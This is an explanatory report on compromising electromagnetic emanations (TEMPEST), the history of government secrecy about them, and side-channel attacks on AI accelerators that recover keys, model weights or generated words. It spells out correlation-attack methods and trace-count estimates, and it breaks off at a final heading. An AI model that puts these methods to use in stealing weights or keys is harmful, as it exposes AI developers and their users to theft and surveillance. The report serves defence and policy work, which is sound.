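# Intelligence agencies, AI hardware security and the use of classified side-channel knowledge in published standards

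## Leaking signals, AI hardware and the agencies concerned

Electronic equipment emits unintended signals, some of which carry information about the data inside. Governments have studied these leaks for decades, both to protect their own machines and to spy on other people's, and they keep much of what they have learned secret. The leaks now matter to AI companies too, because their hardware leaks like any other and holds files that foreign intelligence services would like to copy. Companies can use published standards to help stop the leaks, but the most detailed knowledge is in documents that most of their engineers are not allowed to read.

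### How a working circuit leaks

A cheap AM radio tuned between stations buzzes when placed next to a running computer, and the buzz changes when the computer goes from sitting idle to copying a large file. The computer emits this signal unintentionally. Its chips contain billions of tiny switches called transistors. Each one moves a little electric charge when it switches, and moving charge produces an electromagnetic field that spreads beyond the case. After listening for a while, someone across the desk could tell whether the computer was busy.

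Better equipment can extract far more, because the current depends on the data. When a wire inside a chip goes from 0 to 1, the circuit has to charge it; when the wire stays at 0, almost no current flows. Changing an eight-bit number from 00000000 to 11111111 therefore draws a larger pulse of current than changing it to 00000001, because eight wires change instead of one. An observer who measures the pulse learns something about the number. According to *Side-channel Attacks*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, the field around a chip also varies with the data, and a small probe can locate the leak in a particular block of circuitry more precisely than a measurement on the power leads. Engineers call one recording of such a signal during an operation a trace.

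A side channel is an unintended physical or timing signal that lets an observer infer what a device is processing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes public technical standards, describes two kinds of observation in its online glossary entry for *side channel*. An attacker may watch how a program behaves, for instance how long it runs or how it uses memory, or may measure the hardware's power consumption or electromagnetic field while the program runs. Attackers usually want to steal secrets such as cryptographic keys.

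A compromising emanation is a side-channel signal (radio, electrical, acoustic or optical) that leaves the equipment and carries information about protected data. Under NIST's *compromising emanations* entry, the signal must be unintentional, and someone who intercepted and analyzed it would learn what the equipment was handling. The steady hum of a power supply does not qualify because it does not reveal this information. Other side channels stay inside the machine. For example, one customer's program on a shared cloud server may infer another's activity from small delays.

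TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of compromising emanations, as defined in NIST's *TEMPEST* entry. The word began as a classified codename. IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* notes that people now also use it for eavesdropping on these emanations and for the standards meant to prevent it.

Those standards rely heavily on attenuation, the reduction of a signal by shielding or distance. The buzz on the radio fades when the radio is moved across the room, and may disappear when the computer is shut in a metal box. Engineers state the reduction in decibels, as 20 × log₁₀(amplitude before ÷ amplitude after). A reduction of 20 decibels cuts the amplitude tenfold, 40 a hundredfold and 60 a thousandfold. According to IEEE, a Faraday cage, a closed metal enclosure, reduces signals by tens of decibels. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so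 an antenna ten times as far away receives a signal 20 decibels weaker. IEEE says an eavesdropper could reconstruct the picture on an old cathode-ray monitor from up to one kilometer away. By the same arithmetic, a 40-decibel enclosure would reduce that range to ten meters.

A weakened signal still carries information. If a device repeats the same operation, an eavesdropper can record many traces and average them, which cancels much of the random noise and leaves the signal. The noise falls with the square root of the number of traces, so a hundred times as many traces make up for 20 decibels of attenuation. Anyone who sets a limit on emissions must therefore make assumptions about how close an attacker can get, how long the attacker can listen and how good the receiver is, all of which intelligence agencies are well placed to know.

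### What an AI data center contains

An AI data center houses computers that train AI models and run them for users. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, divides its computing environment into four zones. The computing zone contains racks of servers. Each server has ordinary processors, called the host computer, which load data and assign work. It usually also has several AI accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. High-bandwidth memory beside each accelerator holds the numbers the chip needs at that moment. Very fast links such as NVLink join the accelerators within a rack, and a second network joins the racks, so thousands of chips can work on one model.

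The storage zone holds training data and finished models. Users and outside systems enter through the access zone, where machines check their identity. Administrators configure and monitor everything from the management zone.

All of this needs electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat, so a data center also contains transformers, power cables, fans, pumps and their control systems. Guo and Tomlinson leave power and cooling out of their analysis, along with the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff, and assign them to a separate initiative. This division is sensible for computer security in general but fits leaking signals less well, because they pass between the computers and the building. A power cable can act as an antenna and conduct a signal out of the room, and IEEE counts the sound of cooling fans among the emissions that can reflect what a machine is computing.

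The most valuable secrets in an AI data center are the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, lists weights and training data as the intellectual property at risk. It also lists the danger that an intruder sabotages a training run, which doesn't require stealing anything.

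Encryption keys protect a model's weights in storage and in transit between machines. They are far smaller than the weights, so a slow leak can reveal them much sooner. A common type of key is 256 bits long, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up eight trillion bits. Through a leak of one bit per second, an eavesdropper would have the key in a little over four minutes and the weights in about 250,000 years. The key is useful only to someone who also obtains the encrypted file, but that file may be easier to get because its owner relies on the encryption and guards the copy less closely.

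The essentials of a company's research methods, meaning how it designs, trains and corrects its models, may fit on a few pages. Some of them could also show in patterns of hardware activity, such as how many chips work together and how often they stop to exchange results.

### The agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign signals and protects sensitive US systems. In a press release of October 20, NSA (2026) describes its role as leading the government in cryptology, which covers both jobs. Both draw on the same knowledge. A technique for reading a foreign ministry's computers through a wall would also work against an American laboratory, and if the agency publishes a way to block it, foreign governments can use that defense too.

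The NSA office closest to this subject is the Super Intelligence Security Center. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's outgoing director, announced it in September 2023 as the AI security center, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). In *NSA AI Security Center*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted a news report that traced the center to an NSA study that identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. The plan from the start was for the center to turn secret knowledge into advice. Nakasone wanted it to be the "focal point for leveraging foreign intelligence insights" and to contribute to guidelines on best practice.

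The advice is mainly for people working on national security systems (the government's intelligence, military and classified systems) and for the defense industrial base (the companies that supply the military). The page for the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* gives the secure development and use of AI in these two areas as the center's purpose. The center also looks for partners in industry and universities more widely, but a company that sells chatbots to the public and has no defense work is not its main responsibility.

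NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce and publishes guidelines that anyone can download. Companies may choose whether to follow them. The guidelines don't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems agree, according to a legal notice in Guo and Tomlinson's draft. A separate body, the Committee on National Security Systems, issues instructions for those systems. It also maintains a glossary meant to give the military, the intelligence agencies and civilian agencies such as NIST one set of terms. NIST's public definitions of compromising emanations and TEMPEST come from that glossary, so secret and public work on the subject already share some vocabulary.

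NIST's AI center began as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include acting as industry's main contact in the government, making voluntary agreements with AI developers and leading unclassified tests of what their models can do. The center coordinates with the intelligence agencies on test methods. Tomlinson, who wrote the data center draft with one other person, works there.

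The center is small for such a list. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The center had no permanent director then, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

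"Super Intelligence" in these names covers the same systems as "artificial intelligence" and does not mean machines cleverer than people. President Trump told federal agencies to use the new term in place of the old one in an executive order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI. Documents from before that autumn use the earlier names for the same offices.

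The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. The director, currently Jay Clayton, heads a community of 18 organizations, by ODNI's count, and is responsible for getting them to share information. One of the office's centers leads the government's counterintelligence, the work of protecting secrets from foreign spies. The agenda that NIST (2026) published for its July workshop on AI data center security also lists remarks from an ODNI official, Saleela Khanum Salahuddin, right after NIST's welcome and before that morning's speakers from Qualcomm, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business. The comment period for the data center draft began five days after the workshop.

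### What classification does

A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would damage national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set three levels: Confidential for information whose release could cause damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To read a classified document, a person must have a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the document's contents for an assigned job. A Top Secret clearance alone therefore does not give someone access to a file on how far a particular device leaks. The most closely held intelligence is further restricted to lists of approved readers, who may read it only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building accredited for the purpose.

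To see classified material, a company needs a sponsor, either a government agency or a contractor with clearance, that has a reason to share it, usually a contract. The government then examines who owns and controls the company, and inspects its premises if it will store classified documents there. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance, which excludes many of the researchers AI companies recruit abroad.

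Having a few cleared employees is of limited help to a company. If two engineers read in a government room that a certain cable in a server rack needs a filter, they cannot put the reason in a design document or an email to the supplier, or tell an uncleared manager why the filter is worth the money. They need an unclassified version of the instruction, which only the government can release.

Officials can also restrict a document without classifying all of it. The notice in NSA's *NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92* (1992), a laboratory test standard for compromising emanations, is marked "For Official Use Only" and refers contractors to their government agency for questions about distribution, so a company without such an agency had nobody to ask. The government later released a version of the standard, but the public versions are heavily redacted. According to IEEE, most of the test procedures and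 the emission limits that approved equipment must meet remain classified.

This kind of secrecy binds the people to whom the government has given access, but it usually does not stop a university laboratory or a foreign intelligence service from finding the same leak independently.

Intelligence agencies could put more of their classified knowledge about leaking signals into public standards. AI companies without cleared staff could then protect themselves, as could their suppliers. But foreign intelligence services would also read the standards. They could repair their own equipment, which would deprive the NSA of a source of intelligence, or infer from an unusually specific requirement where to point an antenna. Whether the agencies should share more has become a practical question with a draft for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels of protection that the research organization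 RAND defined in 2024, and a 2026 letter from members of Congress.

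## How knowledge of leaking signals became secret and was rediscovered

The US military learned during the Second World War that its cipher machines leaked signals, forgot this, and learned it again in 1951. The Soviet Union had probably found out by 1954. The public first saw a convincing demonstration in 1985, when a Dutch engineer read a computer screen from the street with a television set.

### A leak found, forgotten and found again

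During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy sent secret messages by teletypewriter, an electric typewriter that transmits over a wire. A Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2 mixer enciphered each message by combining it with a secret key. In 1943, while one of these mixers was running in a Bell laboratory, a researcher noticed that an oscilloscope (an instrument that plots voltage over time) in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the mixer stepped. By studying the spikes, the researcher could read the unenciphered message. This account comes from the NSA's *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem* (1972), an article classified Secret that the agency released with cuts in 2007.

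Bell had sold the mixer as secure, so it told the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, about the faint signals. Officers doubted anyone could use them outside a laboratory and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, across the road from a Signal Corps cipher center and about 80 feet away. They recorded signals for an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text the center had been processing.

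Bell then built a modified mixer that held the signals in, but the machine had to be almost completely enclosed, so it overheated and its controls and working parts were hard to reach. The Signal Corps rejected it and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centers. That zone extended only about 50 feet from its center, so it would not have kept out the Bell engineers.

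After the war most of the people involved went back to civilian life, and the files were scattered or destroyed. Secrecy probably made the knowledge easier to lose, because no account had been published. In 1951 the CIA tested the same model of mixer, read plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line, and asked the NSA's predecessor whether it was interested.

This time the government examined all its other cipher machines, and every one it tested radiated. In machines that encipher with turning wheels called rotors, the voltage on the power line varied with the number of rotors moving. An ordinary microphone in the same room could also record the sound of a machine well enough for an analyst to recover the text. Fixes came slowly. Engineers modified teletypewriters to give off one spike per character instead of five, but the size of the spike still depended on the character, and analysts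 could read it quickly.

In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, although teletypewriters produced less interference. The NSA article presents this as a puzzle, and the likely explanation is that Soviet engineers knew what the signals carried. If so, the United States kept its secret for at most 11 years from the country that mattered most. The limits look like an early sanitized requirement, a published rule that sets the protection a device needs without revealing the attack behind it, but they were specific enough to make a rival's experts suspicious.

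More direct evidence came in 1962, when an American officer in Japan found a hidden antenna about 100 feet from a US cipher center. It disappeared before anyone could examine it. In 1964 Americans also found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy, and a metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area.

Western agencies exploited leaks as well. *Compromising emanations* (Kuhn, 2003) retells a story from the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former scientist at the British security service MI5. In 1960 Britain wanted to know France's position on British entry to the European Economic Community but could not break the French diplomatic cipher. MI5 and the signals agency GCHQ tapped the telex cable from the French embassy in London and found a faint second signal under the enciphered one, which carried the plain text.

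### The 1981 policy and the 1986 review

A national policy of January 16, 1981 instructed federal agencies to protect classified information against compromising emanations. The procedures followed in January 1984 in NACSI 5004, an instruction classified Secret. Agencies were supposed to evaluate each site first and then pay only for the protection it needed.

The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, visited 23 defense offices and 23 contractors for *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986). It found some units buying protected equipment without checking whether they needed it, and others processing secrets without any check. One contractor had planned two shielded rooms, but carried out an evaluation and saved an estimated $800,000 with cheaper measures. TEMPEST protection was costing an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars a year across the Defense Department. The Pentagon had already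 complained of the expense in *TEMPEST Countermeasures Applied to Industry* (1984), a memo telling the military services that protection at contractors often went far beyond national policy.

Restricted distribution also kept some officers from following NACSI 5004, although GAO mainly blamed the Pentagon's failure to issue its own regulation. More than a year after the document came out, two of the ten Air Force TEMPEST officers GAO visited had no copy. An Army officer called it "an excellent money-saving document" and reported that another command had tried to keep field units from learning of it. Army officials thought it was too general for use in the field.

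The NSA also objected to GAO's report. It considered the contents "extremely sensitive" and damaging if made public, but declined to classify them. GAO replied that the same information was readily available in unclassified sources, and published the report.

The Defense Department responded with a new directive, also classified, in February 1990. GAO's page on the review lists all three of its recommendations as implemented, with a warning that contractors could still face inconsistent requirements. GAO had examined compliance and cost but had not tested whether the countermeasures would stop an eavesdropper.

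### The open rediscoveries

Kuhn traces the first open mention of the risk to 1966, though that mention included no technical details. In 1984 a Swedish government committee issued an 18-page booklet warning businesses about leaks through sound, radio, cables and video.

Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch telephone company, made the problem widely known. His paper *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985) explains that a cathode-ray monitor draws its picture line by line, as a television does, and amplifies the video signal to several hundred volts. The signal it radiates therefore closely resembles a television broadcast. An ordinary TV set could show the picture, but the picture would drift across the screen because the radiated signal lacks the timing pulses that hold a broadcast picture still. Van Eck generated these pulses using about $15 of electronics.

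The team received a clear picture from monitors with plastic cases at a distance of about 50 meters, and from those with metal cases at about 10 meters. Van Eck estimated that a better antenna and frequency would extend the range to about one kilometer for plastic cases and 200 meters for metal ones. None of the monitors exceeded the proposed limits on radio interference, so a manufacturer could comply with the limits and still sell a monitor that a neighbor could read. In February 1985 the team parked a van with a ten-meter mast in London and picked up images from screens inside buildings, while many people watched and nobody asked what the team was doing.

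Van Eck's work came 42 years after Bell's discovery. The gap is shorter for computers, which armed forces had known to leak since at least the early 1960s. The NSA has not disclosed when it first read a display from its leaking signals. More importantly, van Eck showed that this eavesdropping could be done cheaply. People had assumed that it required professionals with very sophisticated equipment, so they had left business computers unprotected.

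In 1996 the American cryptographer Paul Kocher published an attack that finds a secret key by measuring only how long operations take. Some encryption methods raise a number to a secret power, which is the key. Simple software works through the key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication whenever a bit is 1. The time each multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers involved. An attacker times many operations, guesses the first bit and calculates how long that step should have taken for each message. If the guess is right, subtracting the calculated times from the measured totals reduces the variation among them. The attacker then moves on to the next bit. No public date exists for when an intelligence agency first knew of this method.

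Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun followed in 1999 with differential power analysis. The attacker records the power a chip draws during many encryptions of known texts, then guesses a small part of the key. For DES, the standard cipher of the time, guessing six bits is enough, so there are only 64 possibilities. For each guess, the attacker predicts whether a certain bit inside the calculation was 0 or 1 in each recording, sorts the recordings into two piles by that prediction, averages each pile and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is close to zero if the guess is wrong, because the piles are effectively random, but it spikes at the moment the chip handles the bit if the guess is right. Kuhn notes that the attacker does not need to know in detail how the chip's software works, because the leaking instruction can be located from the statistics. Researchers later read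 magnetic fields in a similar way, and attacked an encryption accelerator inside a closed server from five meters away.

NSA engineers were struggling with leaks through power lines by 1955, at least 44 years before "Differential Power Analysis" described a statistical method that sorts thousands of power traces. Counting moving rotors is much cruder than that, however, and it is not public when an agency first used the statistical method.

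*Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays* (2004), by Markus Kuhn of the University of Cambridge, showed that van Eck's results still mattered as cathode-ray monitors disappeared. Flat panels were at least as vulnerable, because they too receive the same image repeatedly through cables that leak even when shielded. A display that refreshes 60 times a second sends 3,600 copies of a still page every minute, and an eavesdropper who averages them cuts random noise by a factor of 60, or about 36 decibels. Kuhn also read cathode-ray screens from the flicker of their light after it had bounced off a wall. It is not publicly known whether any agency had done this before.

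The codename TEAPOT became public before the details of the work behind it. An NSA document partly declassified in 1999 defines TEAPOT as the study of compromising emanations that an attacker deliberately provokes. In 1998, Kuhn had described experiments in which software made a computer broadcast data on purpose. Beckendorf (2026), in *Reviving TEMPEST Attacks With An Injected Signal*, reported another way to provoke emanations in September. Researchers aimed a radio signal at modern electronics that otherwise gave off nothing significant, and the circuits mixed it with their own signals and sent the result back out. The researchers recovered sound from headphones and a telephone, from up to 30 meters away with an amplifier. The agencies have not revealed how much of this they could already do when they chose the name.

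### Four countermeasures

Distance is the cheapest protection where land is available. In the 1950s the NSA's predecessor told its intercept stations to control 200 feet in every direction. The NSA has said this figure was arbitrary and was the largest zone most stations could manage. In open air, a signal received at 200 feet is about 8 decibels weaker than at 80 feet, the distance at Varick Street. Van Eck expected a directional antenna to gain at least 10 decibels, which would more than make up for that loss.

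Metal shielding enclosures need openings for air, cables and people, and signals can leak through each opening. Van Eck estimated that shielding and related measures could double or triple the price of a monitor.

Filtering removes unwanted signals from power and data lines. After the CIA's discovery in 1951, filters worked fairly well on the mixer's cables but did not stop the signals it radiated through the air. A site usually needs both filters and shields, since a signal blocked on one route may still leave by the other.

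Masking hides one signal among many. Stations that could not control the surrounding 200 feet could instead run at least ten teletypewriters at once. Van Eck tested the idea with computer terminals and found that it was "not a real solution." Even two terminals of the same model radiate most strongly at different frequencies, so an eavesdropper can tune to one and ignore the rest.

These principles and the government's specifications for building a SCIF are public, but most of the exact limits and test methods are not. NSTISS's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance*, on keeping wires that carry secrets apart from wires that do not, is marked For Official Use Only, though copies are on public websites. The government released parts of the 1992 laboratory standard in 1999, but Kuhn found little in them that was not already in open literature, and even some definitions were missing. The CNSS's *NONSTOP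 Evaluation Standard* (2002) came out in 2014 with deletions. NONSTOP is another codename in this field, and its definition was still classified when the NSA released a group of older documents around 2000, three in full and five in part. On appeal, a review panel declassified more of the NSA's *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1973) but kept other passages secret.

Allied governments are at least as secretive. In 1982, NATO adopted a classified test standard, AMSG 720B. Van Eck understood its procedures to be mainly American. According to Kuhn, even the names of the German government's standards were secret, although some German patents contain hints about the measurement methods.

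### The 2026 memo and letter

Senator Ron Wyden asked the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for members of Congress, what the government was doing about leaking signals. Senator Wyden's office (2026) released the answer, a memo dated January 27. CRS worked only from unclassified and declassified material, and could find no uniform federal policy for limiting TEMPEST risks. Defense and Energy Department rules mention TEMPEST, but CRS could not tell how fully either department had implemented them. The technical specifications were not public. The government's program seemed to focus more on communications equipment, such as cipher machines, than on ordinary computers. The current federal standard for cryptographic modules no longer mentions TEMPEST.

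CRS did not present the threat as urgent for everyone, because ordinary hacking works so well that few attackers need an antenna. A foreign intelligence service might still prefer one in some cases, because listening from a distance leaves no trace. The equipment is easy to buy, but CRS was less sure how much skill an attack takes outside a laboratory.

Van Eck's tests give reason to doubt the CRS memo's suggestion that running many machines at once protects cloud data centers by masking each machine's signals, and the memo offers no measurements from servers. An encryption machine can also leak the text it is encrypting, as the Bell mixer did, so the encryption that the memo recommends may not be enough. Some methods compute on data without ever decrypting it, but as CRS acknowledges, they take extra computing power.

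On March 4, 2026, Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown sent the memo to GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, and asked for a new investigation. Congresswoman Shontel Brown's office's *Brown, Wyden Urge Federal Watchdog to Investigate an Unmonitored Surveillance Technique* (2026) announced the request two days later. The letter puts five questions to GAO:

1. How large is the threat to the government, companies and the public?
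2. How well do the government's own protections work?
3. Can the government release more information that would help the public and companies, without exposing its sources and methods?
4. Could manufacturers build countermeasures into phones and computers, and at what cost?
5. What policies might reduce the threat, including a legal requirement on manufacturers?

Wyden and Brown wrote that these methods could help adversaries steal strategically important technology from American companies, which would include AI developers. They also wrote that the government had never warned the public. This is slightly overstated, because a 2001 federal standard described the attack and recommended shielding, and the NSA posted its history of the problem on its website in 2007, although neither specified how much shielding a company should buy.

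Only someone who can read the classified files can answer the third question properly. GAO's auditors appear to have had such access in 1986, when they left classified details out of their report because the congressman who requested it wanted it unclassified. As of early December 2026, GAO does not appear to have answered the new letter publicly.

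## How signals from AI chips can reveal keys and model weights

Van Eck could read a monitor from the street because its radiation already resembled a television signal. An AI accelerator's radiation can't be read directly because the chip performs thousands of multiplications at once, and the part of the signal that depends on any one number is usually far weaker than the noise around it. To recover that number, an eavesdropper needs to record many traces and analyze them statistically.

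### Guessing a secret and checking the guess

Suppose a chip stores a secret weight as an eight-bit number, which can take 256 values, and multiplies it by inputs that the attacker knows. The attacker can calculate what each of the 256 candidates would produce. If the weight is 17, an input of 3 gives 51, which is 00110011 in binary and contains four ones. An input of 4 gives 68, or 01000100, which contains only two. Setting more wires to 1 takes more current, so if the weight is 17, the first input should produce a stronger signal than the second. Over thousands of inputs, the attacker can calculate a distinct pattern of strong and weak signals for each candidate. The attacker then compares these patterns with the recorded traces and keeps the candidate that fits best.

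Fit is measured by correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means the prediction and measurement rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. *PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) describes the same sequence for attacks on neural networks, in which the attacker models the device, predicts its emissions for each candidate secret, and compares the predictions with measurements. The method is closely related to Kocher, Jaffe and Jun's differential power analysis, but it predicts the signal's strength instead of the value of a single bit.

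Both methods are powerful because they find a secret piece by piece. There are more than 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit keys, too many for anyone to try. But a chip often handles a key one byte at a time, and a byte has only 256 possible values. An attacker who can test each of the 32 bytes separately needs only 8,192 guesses.

The harder problem is collecting enough traces to tell the right guess from the wrong ones. *Power Analysis Attacks*, a textbook by Mangard, Oswald and Popp, devotes a section to estimating the number. The standard estimate is:

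N ≈ 3 + 8 × (z / ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)))²

Here N is the number of traces, ln is the natural logarithm, and ρ (rho) is the correlation that the correct guess would show if the attacker had unlimited traces. The value of z comes from the bell curve and depends on how sure the attacker wants to be; 3.72 corresponds to 99.99% confidence. At that value, a correlation of 0.1 requires about 2,750 traces and a correlation of 0.01 about 277,000. When ρ is small, N is roughly 28/ρ², so halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed.

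### What shielding costs the attacker

The correlation depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) defines this as the variance of the useful signal divided by the variance of the noise, where variance is a measure of fluctuation. Shielding of 20 decibels cuts the signal's amplitude tenfold, which reduces its variance a hundredfold because variance grows with the square of the amplitude. When the signal is already well below the noise, the correlation is proportional to the square root of the ratio, so it falls tenfold and the attacker needs about a hundred times as many traces.

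The table starts from a correlation of 0.1 and assumes, for illustration, that the chip repeats the operation 1,000 times a second.

| Attenuation added | Correlation | Traces needed | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2,750 | 3 seconds |
| 20 dB | 0.01 | 277,000 | 5 minutes |
| 40 dB | 0.001 | 28 million | 8 hours |
| 60 dB | 0.0001 | 2.8 billion | 32 days |
| 80 dB | 0.00001 | 280 billion | 9 years |

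These figures assume that the shield leaves the noise unchanged, which is true of noise from the attacker's receiver. But much of the noise can come from the chip, for instance from another processor core doing unrelated work. A shield weakens that noise along with the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same until both get close to the receiver's noise level. The first 20 decibels of shielding might therefore make almost no difference to an attacker with a very good receiver.

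Owners can also limit how many traces an attacker gets. At the rate in the table, an attacker can collect at most 3.6 million traces per key from a system that changes its key every hour. That is more than enough to recover the key through 20 decibels of shielding, but too few through 40. Weights are harder to protect this way because a company may use the same ones for months to answer every customer.

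Chip designers can also shuffle the order of operations. Narkthong and Xu built a small processor that does a neural network's multiplications in a slightly different random order on each run. A given weight then affects the signal at a different moment in each trace, so comparing traces moment by moment works much less well. Their design adds little delay, whereas an earlier one, ShuffleV, slowed the processor by 14% to 42%. Both were designed for household-device processors, which are far simpler than AI accelerators.

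### Experiments on AI hardware

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used correlation to extract weights from Nvidia chips. Their first target was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots, whose chip has no metal cover over the silicon. They placed a probe just above the chip while it ran a small image-recognition network, and recovered all 288 weights in the network's first layer. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. Both figures are far below the millions needed for an earlier attack by several of the same researchers.

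A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads, and many threads in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same moment. The earlier attack predicted the signal from one thread and treated the others as noise. Horvath and colleagues improved on it by predicting the combined signal of 16 results that shared a weight, so activity previously treated as noise helped reveal the weight. They also combined several moments in each trace when the chip used the same weight. With three moments combined, they could identify one weight after about 10,000 traces.

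By the formula, an attack that needs a tenth as many traces cancels 10 decibels of shielding. An emission limit that only just stops the best current attack may therefore fail against a better one a year later.

The researchers also had to control the inputs. Each result depended on four weights, so they set three of the four inputs to zero to isolate one weight. This method does not work on a language model, which turns each word into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication. Someone typing a prompt chooses only the words and so cannot set individual numbers to zero.

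In a second experiment, Horvath and colleagues moved the antenna one meter away from the chip, with a pane of glass in between. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta language model with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers. They recorded two million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and looked for the eighth weight in each of three matrices (large tables of weights).

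Horvath and colleagues assumed they already knew the first seven weights in each case, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. With two million traces, they had identified one weight and narrowed down two more, out of a billion in the model. An attacker who didn't know the first seven weights might have to test up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 18 trillion, for every weight. They call the attack a proof of concept that is not yet practical, and write that metal shielding would stop it.

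Less detailed information was much easier to get. The same antenna showed how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model had generated, and how the time per token grew when the card handled more requests at once. An eavesdropper could use this to learn something about how a company runs its models without recovering any weights.

A model's output can leak as well. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues ran a version of the same Llama model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer about the size of a credit card. They held a probe against the underside of the circuit board, opposite the processor, and recorded 120,750 traces, each while the model wrote one of 50 words related to health or privacy, such as "cancer" or "depression". They then trained an image-recognition network on pictures of most of the traces. Given a new trace,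 the network named the right word 97.2% of the time, against 2% for random guessing.

The attacker does most of the work before eavesdropping, by collecting hundreds or thousands of labeled traces per word from a similar device. A single trace can then be enough to recognize a word. With 250 training traces per word, accuracy was already 89%.

Results for words outside the training set were weaker. The researchers' best method placed the correct token among its top 100 guesses, out of about 128,000, in 67% of cases, but never among its top five. When they tried to reconstruct the user's prompt, they recovered its key word in 88.7% of tests. But every prompt asked the model to say "hello" and one other word, so real conversations would be much harder to reconstruct.

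Alhalawani and colleagues did not try to recover weights. Their method for reading words outside the training set requires a copy of the model's weights, which Meta has published. They also made the measurements easier by fixing the processor's speed and having the board signal when the relevant calculation began. They left GPUs to future research because GPUs run faster and run more calculations at once.

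### Timing and memory attacks

Some side channels work without an antenna, so a metal room doesn't block them. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Intel's recent server processors. These processors have a unit for multiplying matrices that switches off in stages when idle to save power. An instruction that takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit has been used recently can take 20,000 when it has been idle for longer. An attacker who runs a program on the same processor core can time such an instruction to learn whether another program has just used the unit. In some cases, the attacker only needs to time a model's replies over the network.

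Signals from AI chips can reveal decisions that a model makes while running. Some models stop early when they are confident, and they tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. By timing one such language model, Kalyanapu and colleagues could tell with 81% accuracy whether an example had been in the training data. Other models send each token to one of several specialized parts, called experts. The researchers identified the chosen expert every time, but neither attack recovered the model's weights.

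Kalyanapu and colleagues also used the delay to read a computer's memory over a network, with the help of Spectre, a flaw in how processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. They read 0.067 bits per second, provided the target's software already contained suitable code. At that rate, reading a 256-bit key would take about an hour and reading a terabyte almost four million years. They began telling Intel about the problem in May 2023, and Lenovo released a partial fix in June 2024. The most practical complete fix they found raises power consumption by 2% to 12%.

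Other attacks target the encryption that protects data in memory. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the cloud provider's software. Nvidia has extended this protection to its AI accelerators. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), it covers model weights on the processor, on the links between chips and in the GPU's memory. The GPU releases the keys for a session only after receiving cryptographic proof that the machine is genuine, so the security of the weights depends on keeping a few short cryptographic keys secret.

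In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks on these environments, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Both use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the same weakness in current processors, which encrypt the same data at the same address identically until the key changes. In TEE.fail, the attacker records the encrypted traffic and infers secrets from the repetitions. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same physical location, so that data written to one can be reached through the other.

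TEE.fail extracted the complete key that Intel's system uses to prove its authenticity, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). With such a key, an attacker might pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one and persuade a model's owner to send the weights there. *TEE Anchor* describes a robust hardware fix as unrealistic for now. But someone has to open the server to install an interposer, so guards and locks help more here than shielding.

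### How much a leak can carry

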